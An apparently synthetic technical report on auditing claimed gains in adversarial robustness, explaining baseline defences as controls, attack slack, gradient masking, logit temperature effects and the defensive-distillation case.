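# Baseline Defences as Controls for Auditing Claimed Gains in Adversarial Robustness

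## What a robustness comparison measures and what a control is for

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where a change too slight for a person to notice can cause a wrong label. Researchers first described the problem around 2013 and have since proposed many defences. A paper proposing one usually includes a table in which the new method beats an older one, the baseline defence, by some number of percentage points. Many of these margins have not lasted. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that most proposed defences soon turn out to have rested on an incorrect or incomplete evaluation.

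An auditor of a claimed robustness gain (a peer reviewer, a benchmark maintainer, or a software agent that re-runs published code) has to find out whether the gain exists and whether the proposed idea produced it. Older defences help with both questions because they can serve as controls. A control is a case whose result the experimenter already knows, or one that differs from the case under study in a single respect, so that a difference in the result has only one possible cause.

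### What the numbers refer to

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within set limits, so that the model gets it wrong. The threat model specifies those limits, along with what the attacker wants and knows. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular wrong label (a targeted attack). In the white-box setting, the attacker knows everything about the network and its defence, including the weights. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Defence papers mostly claim white-box robustness, in keeping with the old security rule that a system should not depend on the secrecy of its design.

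The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to the input, measured in a stated norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε, while the ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of pixel values. Some papers round it to 0.031.

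Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it would still classify correctly whatever the attacker did within the budget:

$$A(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\, f(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon \,\big]$$

The unaltered input is one of the allowed x′, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) show in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that robust error equals ordinary error plus "boundary error", the share of inputs that the model gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. They also construct a two-class problem in which the classifier with the best possible clean accuracy is right on every clean input and wrong on every input under attack, while a classifier that always gives the same answer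 is right half the time in both conditions. A defence can therefore gain robust accuracy by losing clean accuracy, and a comparison that omits clean accuracy hides that loss.

### Two baseline defences and the attack inside them

The most used baseline comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote robust training as a problem with two nested parts:

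$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the change to the input and L for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the most damaging change within the budget. The outer minimum is ordinary training, carried out on the damaged inputs. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which for the ℓ∞ norm repeats the step

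$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which each pixel must move to raise the loss. At each step, the attack moves every pixel by a step size α in that direction, and the projection Π clips the result back into the allowed budget around the original image. The search begins at a random point inside the budget. The number after the name is the number of steps, so PGD-20 takes twenty. PGD adversarial training runs this attack on every batch of training images and updates the weights on the perturbed images. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8 on the scale of pixel values.

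TRADES, the defence that Zhang and colleagues built on their analysis, keeps the ordinary loss on clean inputs and adds a penalty for any change in the prediction under attack:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The second term does not use the true label y, because the attack looks for the input whose prediction differs most from the clean prediction. At the clean input the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero, so the search has to start from a slightly randomised copy. Zhang and colleagues wrote the weight as 1/λ. Later work often writes it as a multiplier β, as in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022). *SORA* (2026),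 a paper on fast adversarial training that still includes TRADES in its comparisons, gives both forms and sets β = 1/λ = 6.

An auditor should check which value of β a paper used for its TRADES baseline, because β sets the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 on a small CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 26.53% to 50.64% and clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. A new method can therefore beat TRADES by twenty points in robust accuracy just because the baseline used a poorly chosen β.

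### Attacks and how they fail

Attack strength is how thoroughly an attack searches within the budget. It depends on the number and size of the steps, the number of restarts, the loss the attack maximises, and whether anyone has adapted it to the defence. Because authors choose these settings differently, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed four-part test that needs no tuning, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

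- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss (the usual training loss) is a form of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- Targeted Auto-PGD runs the same search towards each of nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss (the "difference of logits ratio") that stays the same if one multiplies all the logits, the model's raw class scores, by a constant.
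- The targeted Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary and does not try to maximise a loss within the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all: it tries random changes and keeps those that bring the scores closer to an error.

An input counts as robust under AutoAttack only if all four attacks in the suite fail on it. AutoAttack is still commonly used. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it to measure the robustness of its models.

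Three of the four parts need gradients, so they are vulnerable to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients misdirect or stall an attack even though adversarial examples exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause this. An operation without a usable derivative gives missing or wrong gradients, randomness at test time makes each gradient a noisy sample, and a very long chain of computation makes gradients vanish or explode. Masking can also arise by accident, even from the scale of the logits, which does not affect the model's decisions.

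Gradient masking can look like robustness. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), which proposes a defence, acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether a method has raised accuracy under attack or only made the attack more difficult. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masking, including a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues objected to how others had come to use the list, because the five signs do not cover every case and a defence that shows none of them may still rely on masking.

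The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed against a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. But calling an evaluation adaptive guarantees little. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences, even though the defences' creators had already run adaptive evaluations on nearly all of them. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Croce and Hein had proposed AutoAttack as the minimal test for a new defence and had not claimed that it automated adaptive attacks.

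### Slack, and how it becomes a reported gain

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. An attack that finds an adversarial example within the perturbation budget proves that the model is not robust on that input, but an attack that finds none may have missed one. Athalye and colleagues called this an asymmetry, because one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Carlini and colleagues add that the exact worst case is usually intractable to compute.

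Slack is a convenient name for the distance between the measured value and the true one. Write $A(f)$ for the true robust accuracy of a model f on a given set of test inputs, and $\hat{A}_a(f)$ for the accuracy that attack a leaves standing. The slack is

$$s_a(f) = \hat{A}_a(f) - A(f) \ \ge\ 0$$

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. The network was the same each time, so the one-step figure overestimated its robustness by at least 10.3 percentage points.

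In rare cases, a proven lower bound on robust accuracy limits the slack, which is the gap between measured and true robust accuracy. Croce and Hein tested a classifier of handwritten digits whose training made it possible to prove a lower bound of 93.32%. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so its slack was at most 0.64 points. The published figure had been 96.38%, so its slack was between 2.42 and 3.06 points. For the CIFAR-10 defences that people usually compare, no proven bound is close to the measured values, so the slack is unknown.

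Now subtract the baseline's measured accuracy from that of the new defence. Each is a true value plus a slack, which gives

$$\hat{A}(f_{\text{new}}) - \hat{A}(f_{\text{base}}) = \big[A(f_{\text{new}}) - A(f_{\text{base}})\big] + \big[s(f_{\text{new}}) - s(f_{\text{base}})\big]$$

The reported gain is the true gain plus the slack of the new defence minus the slack of the baseline, where slack is the share of test inputs that are vulnerable but that the attack misses. In an invented example, the new defence has a true robust accuracy of 47% and the baseline has 48%. The attack misses vulnerable inputs making up 7% of the test set for the new defence and 2% for the baseline. The paper's table therefore shows 54% against 50%, a gain of four points, although the new defence is one point less robust.

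Running the same attack on both models does not remove the problem, because slack depends on both the attack and the model. With identical settings, PGD-20 may estimate one network's robust accuracy closely but stall on another and overestimate its robust accuracy. The slacks cancel only if the two models are about equally easy to search.

Croce and Hein's results contain a real counterpart to the invented case. They list a reported 47.04% for the PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues and a reported 60.6% for a defence that Zhang and Wang published in 2019 (a different Zhang from the author of TRADES). That is a margin of 13.56 points. Under AutoAttack the two models scored 44.04% and 36.64%, and the margin became a deficit of 7.40. The baseline's reported figure held at least 3.00 points of slack and the newer defence's at least 23.96, and the difference between those accounts for the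 whole reversal. TRADES fared quite differently in the same table. Its reported 56.43% fell to 53.08%, a drop of 3.35 points against the baseline's 3.00, so its lead shrank only from 9.39 points to 9.04. (The TRADES model faced a budget of 0.031, about one per cent smaller than 8/255.)

AutoAttack's scores are also upper bounds, so 36.64% against 44.04% proves only that the newer defence's true value is at most 36.64%. The comparison shows that the newer defence is worse only if the baseline's true value is above 36.64%. It probably is, because many people have attacked the baseline and lowered its score only slightly. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% in 2017 and invited others to attack their networks, Athalye and colleagues measured 47% in 2018, and AutoAttack reduced the score to 44.04% in 2020. The second figure is higher than the first because the attacks and the copies of the network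 varied a little. This history makes an established defence a good yardstick, since its measured score is probably close to its true value. A new defence has no such history, because perhaps only its authors have attacked it.

A stronger attack on the new defence alone can only shrink the reported gain, and a stronger attack on the baseline alone can only enlarge it. An auditor who spends a week on an adaptive attack against the new defence but attacks the baseline with default settings therefore replaces the usual bias in favour of the new defence with a bias against it.

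The identity is exact when both models are tested on the same inputs. When they are tested on different samples, sampling error also affects the comparison. With about a thousand images and an accuracy near 50%, each score has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, which is larger than some of the gains that papers report.

### Five controls

The true gain can come from the component that the authors claim as their contribution, from other differences between the two models, or from both. Those other differences are mostly in the recipe, meaning all training settings other than the defence: architecture, data, schedule, weight decay, and the choice of which saved version of the network to test. An auditor therefore has five controls for separating the effects of three things: component, recipe and slack.

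| Control | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model of the same design | Accuracy near zero at the usual budgets | The attack does not work in this set-up |
| Established defence under the same recipe | A score clearly below the new defence, if the claim holds | The recipe produced the gain |
| New defence with its claimed component removed | A clear drop, if the claim holds | The component contributes little |
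| Defence known to be broken | The low score that earlier attackers obtained | The attack is too weak or has a fault |
| Defence of known robustness | Its score under the strongest published attack | Too low: a badly built baseline, or an attack outside the budget. Too high: a weak attack |

The undefended model is the easiest of these controls to run, and it gives the accuracy a defence has to beat. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, trained without any defence, fell from 99.2% to 6.4% accuracy under a one-step attack at ε = 0.3. For defences that also change other parts of the model, Carlini and colleagues suggest removing only the parts meant to provide security and attacking what remains. If the model still looks robust, something not intended as a defence is interfering with the attack. The baseline is also useful at the end of an audit. Tramèr and colleagues reduced most of the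 thirteen defences they attacked to the accuracy of a baseline model, which means those defences added no robustness.

The same-recipe control is for gains that are real but credited to the wrong cause, which even the strongest attack will not expose. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that plain PGD adversarial training, stopped at the right moment, reaches 43.2% robust error, compared with the 43.4% published for TRADES. TRADES's nine-point lead over the 2017 model held under AutoAttack, but the choice of when to stop training could account for a gain of about the same size.

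Removing the claimed component isolates its effect. If the new method is PGD adversarial training plus an extra term, deleting the term gives PGD adversarial training under the new recipe, so the second and third controls are the same. They differ when the new method has several ingredients, and the results can then count against the method. Many papers report that their idea combined with adversarial training beats either alone, but Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations are less robust than adversarial training by itself. One of the defences they examined was ME-Net (2019), which reconstructs each image from a partial sample of its pixels. With adversarial training added, its reported accuracy was 52.8%, but Croce and Hein measured 26.3%, about 18 points below the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues. The recipes differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

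The third control, removing the component, can mislead if the component works by masking gradients. Removing it then narrows the gap between measured and true robust accuracy, so measured accuracy drops just as it would if the component had been a real defence. The test is informative only when the attack on the full version already works around the masking.

Running an attack on a defence known to be broken tests the attack. Athalye and colleagues provide candidates. They found that seven of nine defences accepted at one 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients, and their attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. The best choice is a broken defence that works like the new one, because an attack that is generally strong can still fail against a particular mechanism. One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's survey kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy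 loss, but 0.00% under the targeted version. An auditor who had validated only the first attack, and only on ordinary networks, would have certified a defence with no robustness.

The last control checks the baseline itself. A paper can report a large gain because its authors trained the older defence badly. Both slacks may then be small, and the gain over that copy real. An auditor can run two checks. Attacking the published weights of a well-studied model tests the evaluation code. If the score is far below the accepted one, the attack has probably exceeded the budget, for instance because of a mistake in pixel scale. Retraining the older defence from scratch and comparing the result with the published model tests the training code. The reference value should be the lowest score that any valid attack has achieved so far. Carlini and colleagues say that if a defence first claimed 99% and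 later work reduced that to 80%, the comparison should use 80%, and the original result is wrong.

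## How the temperature of the loss changes what an attack can find

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by the same positive number leaves every prediction unchanged, yet it can raise measured robust accuracy by tens of points. PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the size of the logits as well as their order. A defence that happens to produce very large or very small logits can therefore withstand PGD without being more robust.

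A classifier with K classes turns its logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities with the softmax function. With a loss temperature T, the probability of class j is

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

The traditional temperature is T = 1, as *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) notes. The algebra is easier with α = 1/T, the number that multiplies the logits. A large α concentrates the probability on the top class, and a small α brings every probability close to 1/K for K classes.

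If $z_i > z_j$, then $\alpha z_i > \alpha z_j$ for every positive α, so the predicted class is the same at every temperature. The set of adversarial examples and the true robust accuracy A(f) therefore stay the same, and only the slack can change.

### The gradient of the scaled loss

For an input x whose true class is y, the cross-entropy on the scaled logits is

$$L_\alpha = -\log p_y = -\alpha z_y + \log \sum_k e^{\alpha z_k}$$

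Differentiating with respect to the input gives

$$\nabla_x L_\alpha = -\alpha \nabla_x z_y + \alpha \sum_k p_k \nabla_x z_k$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so $\nabla_x z_y$ equals $\sum_k p_k \nabla_x z_y$. Substituting this cancels the term for k = y and leaves

$$\nabla_x L_\alpha = \alpha \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \, \nabla_x (z_j - z_y)$$

Each term points in the direction that raises one wrong class relative to the true class, and is weighted by that wrong class's probability. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) start from the same expression in their study of rounding errors, *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*.

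It helps to separate the size of this gradient from its direction. Let $w_j = p_j/(1-p_y)$, so that the weights of the wrong classes add up to 1. Then

$$\nabla_x L_\alpha = \alpha(1-p_y) \sum_{j \neq y} w_j \, \nabla_x (z_j - z_y), \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\alpha z_j}}{\sum_{k \neq y} e^{\alpha z_k}}$$

The factor α(1 − p_y) is positive and the same for every pixel. PGD under the ℓ∞ norm uses only the sign of each gradient component, so this factor has no effect on the step. Attacks under the ℓ2 norm usually divide the gradient by its length, which also removes the factor. With exact arithmetic, a gradient of size 10⁻⁴⁰ would therefore give either attack the same step as a gradient of size 1 in the same direction. Temperature can weaken these attacks only through rounding and through the relative weights $w_j$.

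The size of the gradient matters for attacks that balance the loss against the length of the change, δ. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes an attack that minimises the length of δ plus a constant c times a loss. When that loss was cross-entropy, its average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so no single c suited the whole search.

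### Very large logits

Let the margin $m = z_y - z_j$ be the difference between the logit of the true class $y$ and that of the highest-scoring other class $j$. If the logits of the remaining classes are much lower, $p_y$ is about $1/(1+e^{-\alpha m})$. As the scaled margin $\alpha m$ grows, $p_y$ approaches 1 and the probabilities saturate.

Single precision, the 32-bit number format that most attacks use, represents numbers just above 1 in steps of 2⁻²³, so adding less than half a step to 1 gives exactly 1. The sum $1 + e^{-\alpha m}$ therefore rounds to 1 once αm exceeds 24 ln 2, or about 17, and the computer stores $p_y$ as exactly 1. In the usual implementation, the true class's contribution to the gradient, $(p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y$, then becomes zero.

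The rival's term, $p_j \nabla_x z_j$, stays nonzero at larger margins because floating-point numbers are spaced much more finely near zero. It becomes zero at a scaled margin of about 103, where $e^{-\alpha m}$ falls below 2⁻¹⁴⁹, the smallest positive number in single precision. Between the two thresholds, the attack still raises the rival's score but doesn't account for how each change affects the true class's score, which gives the wrong sign for some pixels. Beyond the second threshold, every term is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD stays at its random starting point and only adds random noise to the input.

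The thresholds for other formats follow from the same arithmetic:

| Number format | Scaled margin at which the true-class term is lost | Scaled margin at which every term is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Half precision (16 bits) | about 8 | about 17 |
| Single precision (32 bits) | about 17 | about 103 |
| Double precision (64 bits) | about 37 | about 744 |

These figures are for the softmax alone. On hardware that replaces the very smallest numbers with zero, all the single-precision terms vanish at a margin of about 87, and later multiplications in the gradient computation can make them vanish at even smaller margins. An auditor can check whether a model is at risk by running it once on the test images and looking at the margins.

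Croce and Hein measured the effect on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. They ran 100 steps of ℓ∞ PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 (they call this divisor α; it is T in this report). With a divisor of 1, almost every component of the gradient was zero on the correctly classified images, and PGD was ineffective. Larger divisors reduced the share of zeros and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. The network and the budget stayed the same, so the drop in measured accuracy was entirely due to error in the original estimate.

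### Very small logits

Small logits cause a different problem, which would occur even with exact arithmetic. As α approaches 0, the exponentials approach 1, so the weight $w_j$ of every wrong class approaches $1/(K-1)$. The attack then raises the average of the wrong logits relative to the true logit, although raising any one of them above the true logit would be enough.

In an example with ten classes, the nearest rival is 1 unit behind the true class and the other eight wrong classes are 5 units behind. At α = 1 the nearest rival has 87% of the weight. At α = 0.1 it has 16%, not much more than the 11% it would get if all nine were equal. If brightening a certain pixel narrows the gap to the nearest rival by 1 unit and widens the gap to each of the other eight by 0.3, the weighted effect at α = 1 is 0.87 − 0.13 × 0.3, or about +0.83, and PGD brightens the pixel. At α = 0.1 the effect is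 0.16 − 0.84 × 0.3, or about −0.10, and PGD darkens it. The sign step moves the pixel by the full step size in both cases, so at α = 0.1 the pixel moves just as far in the wrong direction, despite the weaker gradient.

With exact arithmetic, a very large α would give the nearest rival all the weight, but rounding makes large values harmful. PGD with cross-entropy therefore works best at intermediate scales. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) reports that a model's accuracy under PGD changed markedly when its logits were multiplied by factors from 10⁻³ to 10³.

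### Temperature in training, in the deployed model and in the attack

Papers often mention "the temperature" without saying where it applies. It can enter in three places, and the consequences differ.

| Where T applies | What it changes | Can it change true robust accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | The weights, and so the predictions | Yes |
| Deployed model | The reported probabilities only | No |
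| Attack's loss | The path of the search | No |

Training a network at T = 100 divides the logits by 100 before they reach the loss, so the network has to produce logits about a hundred times larger to reach the same probabilities. Carlini and Wagner (2016) confirmed this on classifiers of handwritten digits in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one trained at T = 100 by defensive distillation, an early defence.

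If the true class of an image leads its nearest rival by 5 units in the scaled logits, the rival's probability during training is about 0.0067. The raw margin is 500. If the deployed model runs at T = 1 and the attack uses its probabilities directly, the rival's probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. Single precision cannot represent a number that small, so the gradient is exactly zero. Double precision can represent it, but $p_y - 1$ still rounds to zero, so the gradient would lose its true-class term. Dividing the logits by 100 inside the attack's loss brings the margin back to 5 and the rival's probability back to 0.0067. The gradient is then about 0.000067 times $\nabla_x(z_j - z_y)$, which is small but has an accurate direction, and the sign step needs only the direction.

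Changing the temperature inside the attack is legitimate because a white-box attacker has the logits and may compute any loss from them. The rescaling is used only to find the altered image, which the unmodified model then classifies. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about its own attack, which multiplies the logits by a constant.

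In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) took a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative and lowered only its temperature after training. This doesn't change the model's predictions on a given text, so accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 88.96%. Accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, rose from 17.82% to 54.35%. They then let the attacker choose a temperature that made the model's probabilities fit a validation set, and accuracy under attack fell back to 17.82%, so the whole 36.5-point gain had come from hindering the attack's search.

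Raising the temperature until a two-class model gave almost exactly 50% to each class increased its accuracy under DeepWordBug, an attack that changes characters, from 20.11% to 32.18%. Fitting the temperature to the validation set removed almost none of that gain, while searching directly for the temperature that made the attack strongest reduced accuracy to 21.98%. The weighting of wrong classes cannot explain the gain, because a two-class model has only one wrong class. Text attacks of this kind try out changes and compare the resulting probabilities, which differed very little near 50%. The cross-entropy derivation therefore covers only part of what temperature does, and attacks that do not follow a gradient need a separate check.

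When Raina and colleagues instead trained the classifier at T = 200 and recalibrated it before attacking, its accuracy under TextFooler was 26.83%, compared with 18.79% for the same training without the raised temperature. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by about one point. The gain under attack may be real, because it survived the recalibration that had removed the false gain.

An auditor should try the same range of temperatures on both models and count an image as broken if the attack succeeds at any of them, because the most effective temperature can differ between models. Hitaj and colleagues ran PGD with the logits multiplied by a factor α. A CIFAR-10 network with ordinary PGD adversarial training had its lowest accuracy at α = 1, while a newer defence called GAIRAT had its lowest at α = 10. The PGD-trained network scored 52.61% at α = 10, against a published 46.73% for PGD-20 without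 scaling, so a table computed entirely at α = 10 would have overstated the baseline's accuracy under attack by about six points.

### Losses that avoid the softmax

One alternative is the margin loss, often called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{j \neq y} z_j - z_y$$

The margin loss is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the input. Its gradient is $\nabla_x(z_j - z_y)$ for the nearest rival j, which is the direction that the cross-entropy gradient would approach if the logits were multiplied by a very large α and there were no rounding. The margin loss doesn't saturate because it contains no exponentials. Multiplying the logits by α multiplies its gradient by α without changing the sign, though Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle still mask the gradient. In tests of seven loss functions for the attack described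 in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a targeted form of the margin loss was the most effective and cross-entropy the least.

Croce and Hein removed the dependence on scale altogether with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss (DLR):

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. To see that scale and shift have no effect, replace every logit z with αz + β, where α is positive. The order of the logits stays the same, so the same classes appear in the formula. In each difference β cancels and α comes out as a factor:

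$$-\frac{(\alpha z_y + \beta) - (\alpha \max_{j \neq y} z_j + \beta)}{(\alpha z_{\pi_1} + \beta) - (\alpha z_{\pi_3} + \beta)} = -\frac{\alpha\,(z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j)}{\alpha\,(z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3})} = L_{\text{DLR}}$$

The proof applies at each input separately, so it also covers a network whose logit scale varies from image to image. If rescaling the logits leaves the loss unchanged at every input, it also leaves the gradient unchanged.

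The denominator uses the third-largest logit because, with the second-largest, the loss would equal −1 for every correctly classified input and have no gradient. The loss therefore needs at least three classes. For an attack towards a chosen class t, the numerator becomes $z_y - z_t$ and the denominator becomes $z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2$, so that the loss is not constant when t is the third-ranked class. AutoAttack uses this version, which needs at least four classes, and the same proof covers it. AutoAttack's FAB attack works with differences of logits, and *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that scaling or shifting the logits does not change FAB's output either.

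A loss can be unaffected by scale without being the strongest. Across 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, Croce and Hein found an average accuracy under Auto-PGD of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. Yu and colleagues used a different form of PGD on a partly different set of models, and found that the margin loss did at least as well as untargeted DLR on every model. Cross-entropy beat both on a few models. It gives some weight to all the other classes, which can help when the nearest rival class at the start of a search is not the easiest to reach.

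A third approach keeps cross-entropy and divides each image's logits by that image's own margin, so that the scaled margin is always 1. The divisor is treated as a constant when computing the gradient. To find out whether 1 is the best value, Yu and colleagues looked for the scale that maximises α(1 − p_y), which makes the nearest rival's term as large as possible compared with the rounding error. With two classes, their condition reduces to $e^t(t-1) = 1$, which gives a scaled margin t of about 1.28. Their analysis assumes a rounding error of fixed size, which suits $p_y - 1$ but exaggerates the error in the small probabilities, because the computer rounds those in proportion to their size. Avoiding the two extremes matters far more than finding the exact optimum, since recomputing the best scale at every step changed robust accuracy by at most 0.19 points on any model they tested.

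### How often real defences are affected

The derivation proves that the scale of the logits can create slack. How many published defences have gained from that slack depends on the margins their networks produce, which can only be found by measurement.

The comparison by Yu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often cross-entropy badly overstates robustness. It did so for one of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks they tested at 8/255. That network, from Atzmon and colleagues, has a clean accuracy of 81.30%, and 100 steps of PGD left 79.12% with cross-entropy and 40.07% with the margin loss. For the other 14 networks, replacing cross-entropy with Yu and colleagues' rescaled version lowered accuracy by between 0.6 and 3.2 points. These networks come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models already tested with AutoAttack, so defences in general may be affected more often.

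Even the smaller differences could mislead an auditor, because many claimed gains are no larger than three points. Yu and colleagues attribute these differences to rounding, but rescaling also changes the weights of the wrong classes, and their experiment does not separate the two effects. Repeating the original attack in double precision at the same temperature would help separate them. If accuracy fell, rounding would be at least part of the cause.

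Saturated logits also do not prove that a published claim is inflated. Atzmon and colleagues reported 43.17% for their network, only about three points above AutoAttack's 40.22%, so their evaluation had largely avoided the problem. A network can also look vulnerable to saturation without suffering from it. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) combined four adversarially trained networks by averaging their softmax outputs, and worried that the softmax might be masking gradients. Their strongest attack, which used the margin loss on the logits, left 49.7% accuracy. When they removed the softmax and averaged the logits, they measured 48.7%, but clean accuracy also fell by about a point.

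## Defences whose gain shrank when the logits were rescaled

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence that trains two networks of the same design at a high temperature T. Once trained, the first network gives each training image a probability for every class, perhaps 60% for a 7 and 40% for a 1 if the handwriting is poor. The second network trains on those probabilities and classifies new images at T = 1.

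The evaluation used a targeted attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. At each step, the attack ranks pixels by how much they favour the target class and sets the highest-ranked ones to an extreme value. It fails if it has not reached the target class after changing 112 pixels. The attack was run on 100 images, with each of the nine wrong classes as a target. The attack success rate is the share of these 900 attempts that reached the target class, so a lower rate is better for the defence. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

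| Training | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91.00% | 92.78% |
| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67.00% |
| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The row for T = 1 is a control because it keeps the distillation but not the raised temperature. The attack still reached more than 90% of its targets in that row, so nearly all of the reported gain came from raising the temperature. The table does not show whether the higher temperature made the network harder to fool or only made adversarial examples harder to find.

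Training at a high softmax temperature T enlarges the logits, which then saturate the softmax when T returns to 1. The gradient shrinks exponentially with the margin between logits, so a margin about 69 units larger is enough to make it 10³⁰ times smaller, even if the network is as easy to fool as before. Papernot and colleagues measured gradients up to 10³⁰ times smaller after distillation and thought that the network had become harder to fool. Raising T makes the probabilities respond less to the input if the logits are fixed, and they expected the weights to keep this insensitivity at T = 1.

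Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence for MNIST at temperature T = 100 and changed the attack in three ways. They divided the logits by 100 before taking gradients of the softmax outputs, scored each pixel with a difference instead of a product, and changed single pixels instead of pairs. The new attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Because they made all three changes together, the result does not completely isolate the effect of temperature, but they report that the gradients vanish without the division and that the new scoring rule helped only slightly.

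The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against a network without distillation, and needed to change 45 pixels on average. Distillation appears to make the network easier to attack in this comparison, which Carlini and Wagner warn isn't entirely fair because they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks. The original attack had reached its target 95.89% of the time on Papernot and colleagues' undistilled MNIST network. When each kind of network is scored by the attack that works best against it, the success rates are 96.4% with distillation and 95.89% without, so the defence makes practically no difference.

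Carlini and Wagner explain the original attack's failure by arguing that large logits make its flaws worse. Logit size alone can explain the failure only if the attack used softmax outputs, but the published description of the attack uses gradients of the logits. With those gradients, multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the score of every pair of pixels by 10,000, which leaves the ranking of the pairs unchanged. The defence's creators told Carlini and Wagner privately that they had used softmax outputs when attacking distilled networks.

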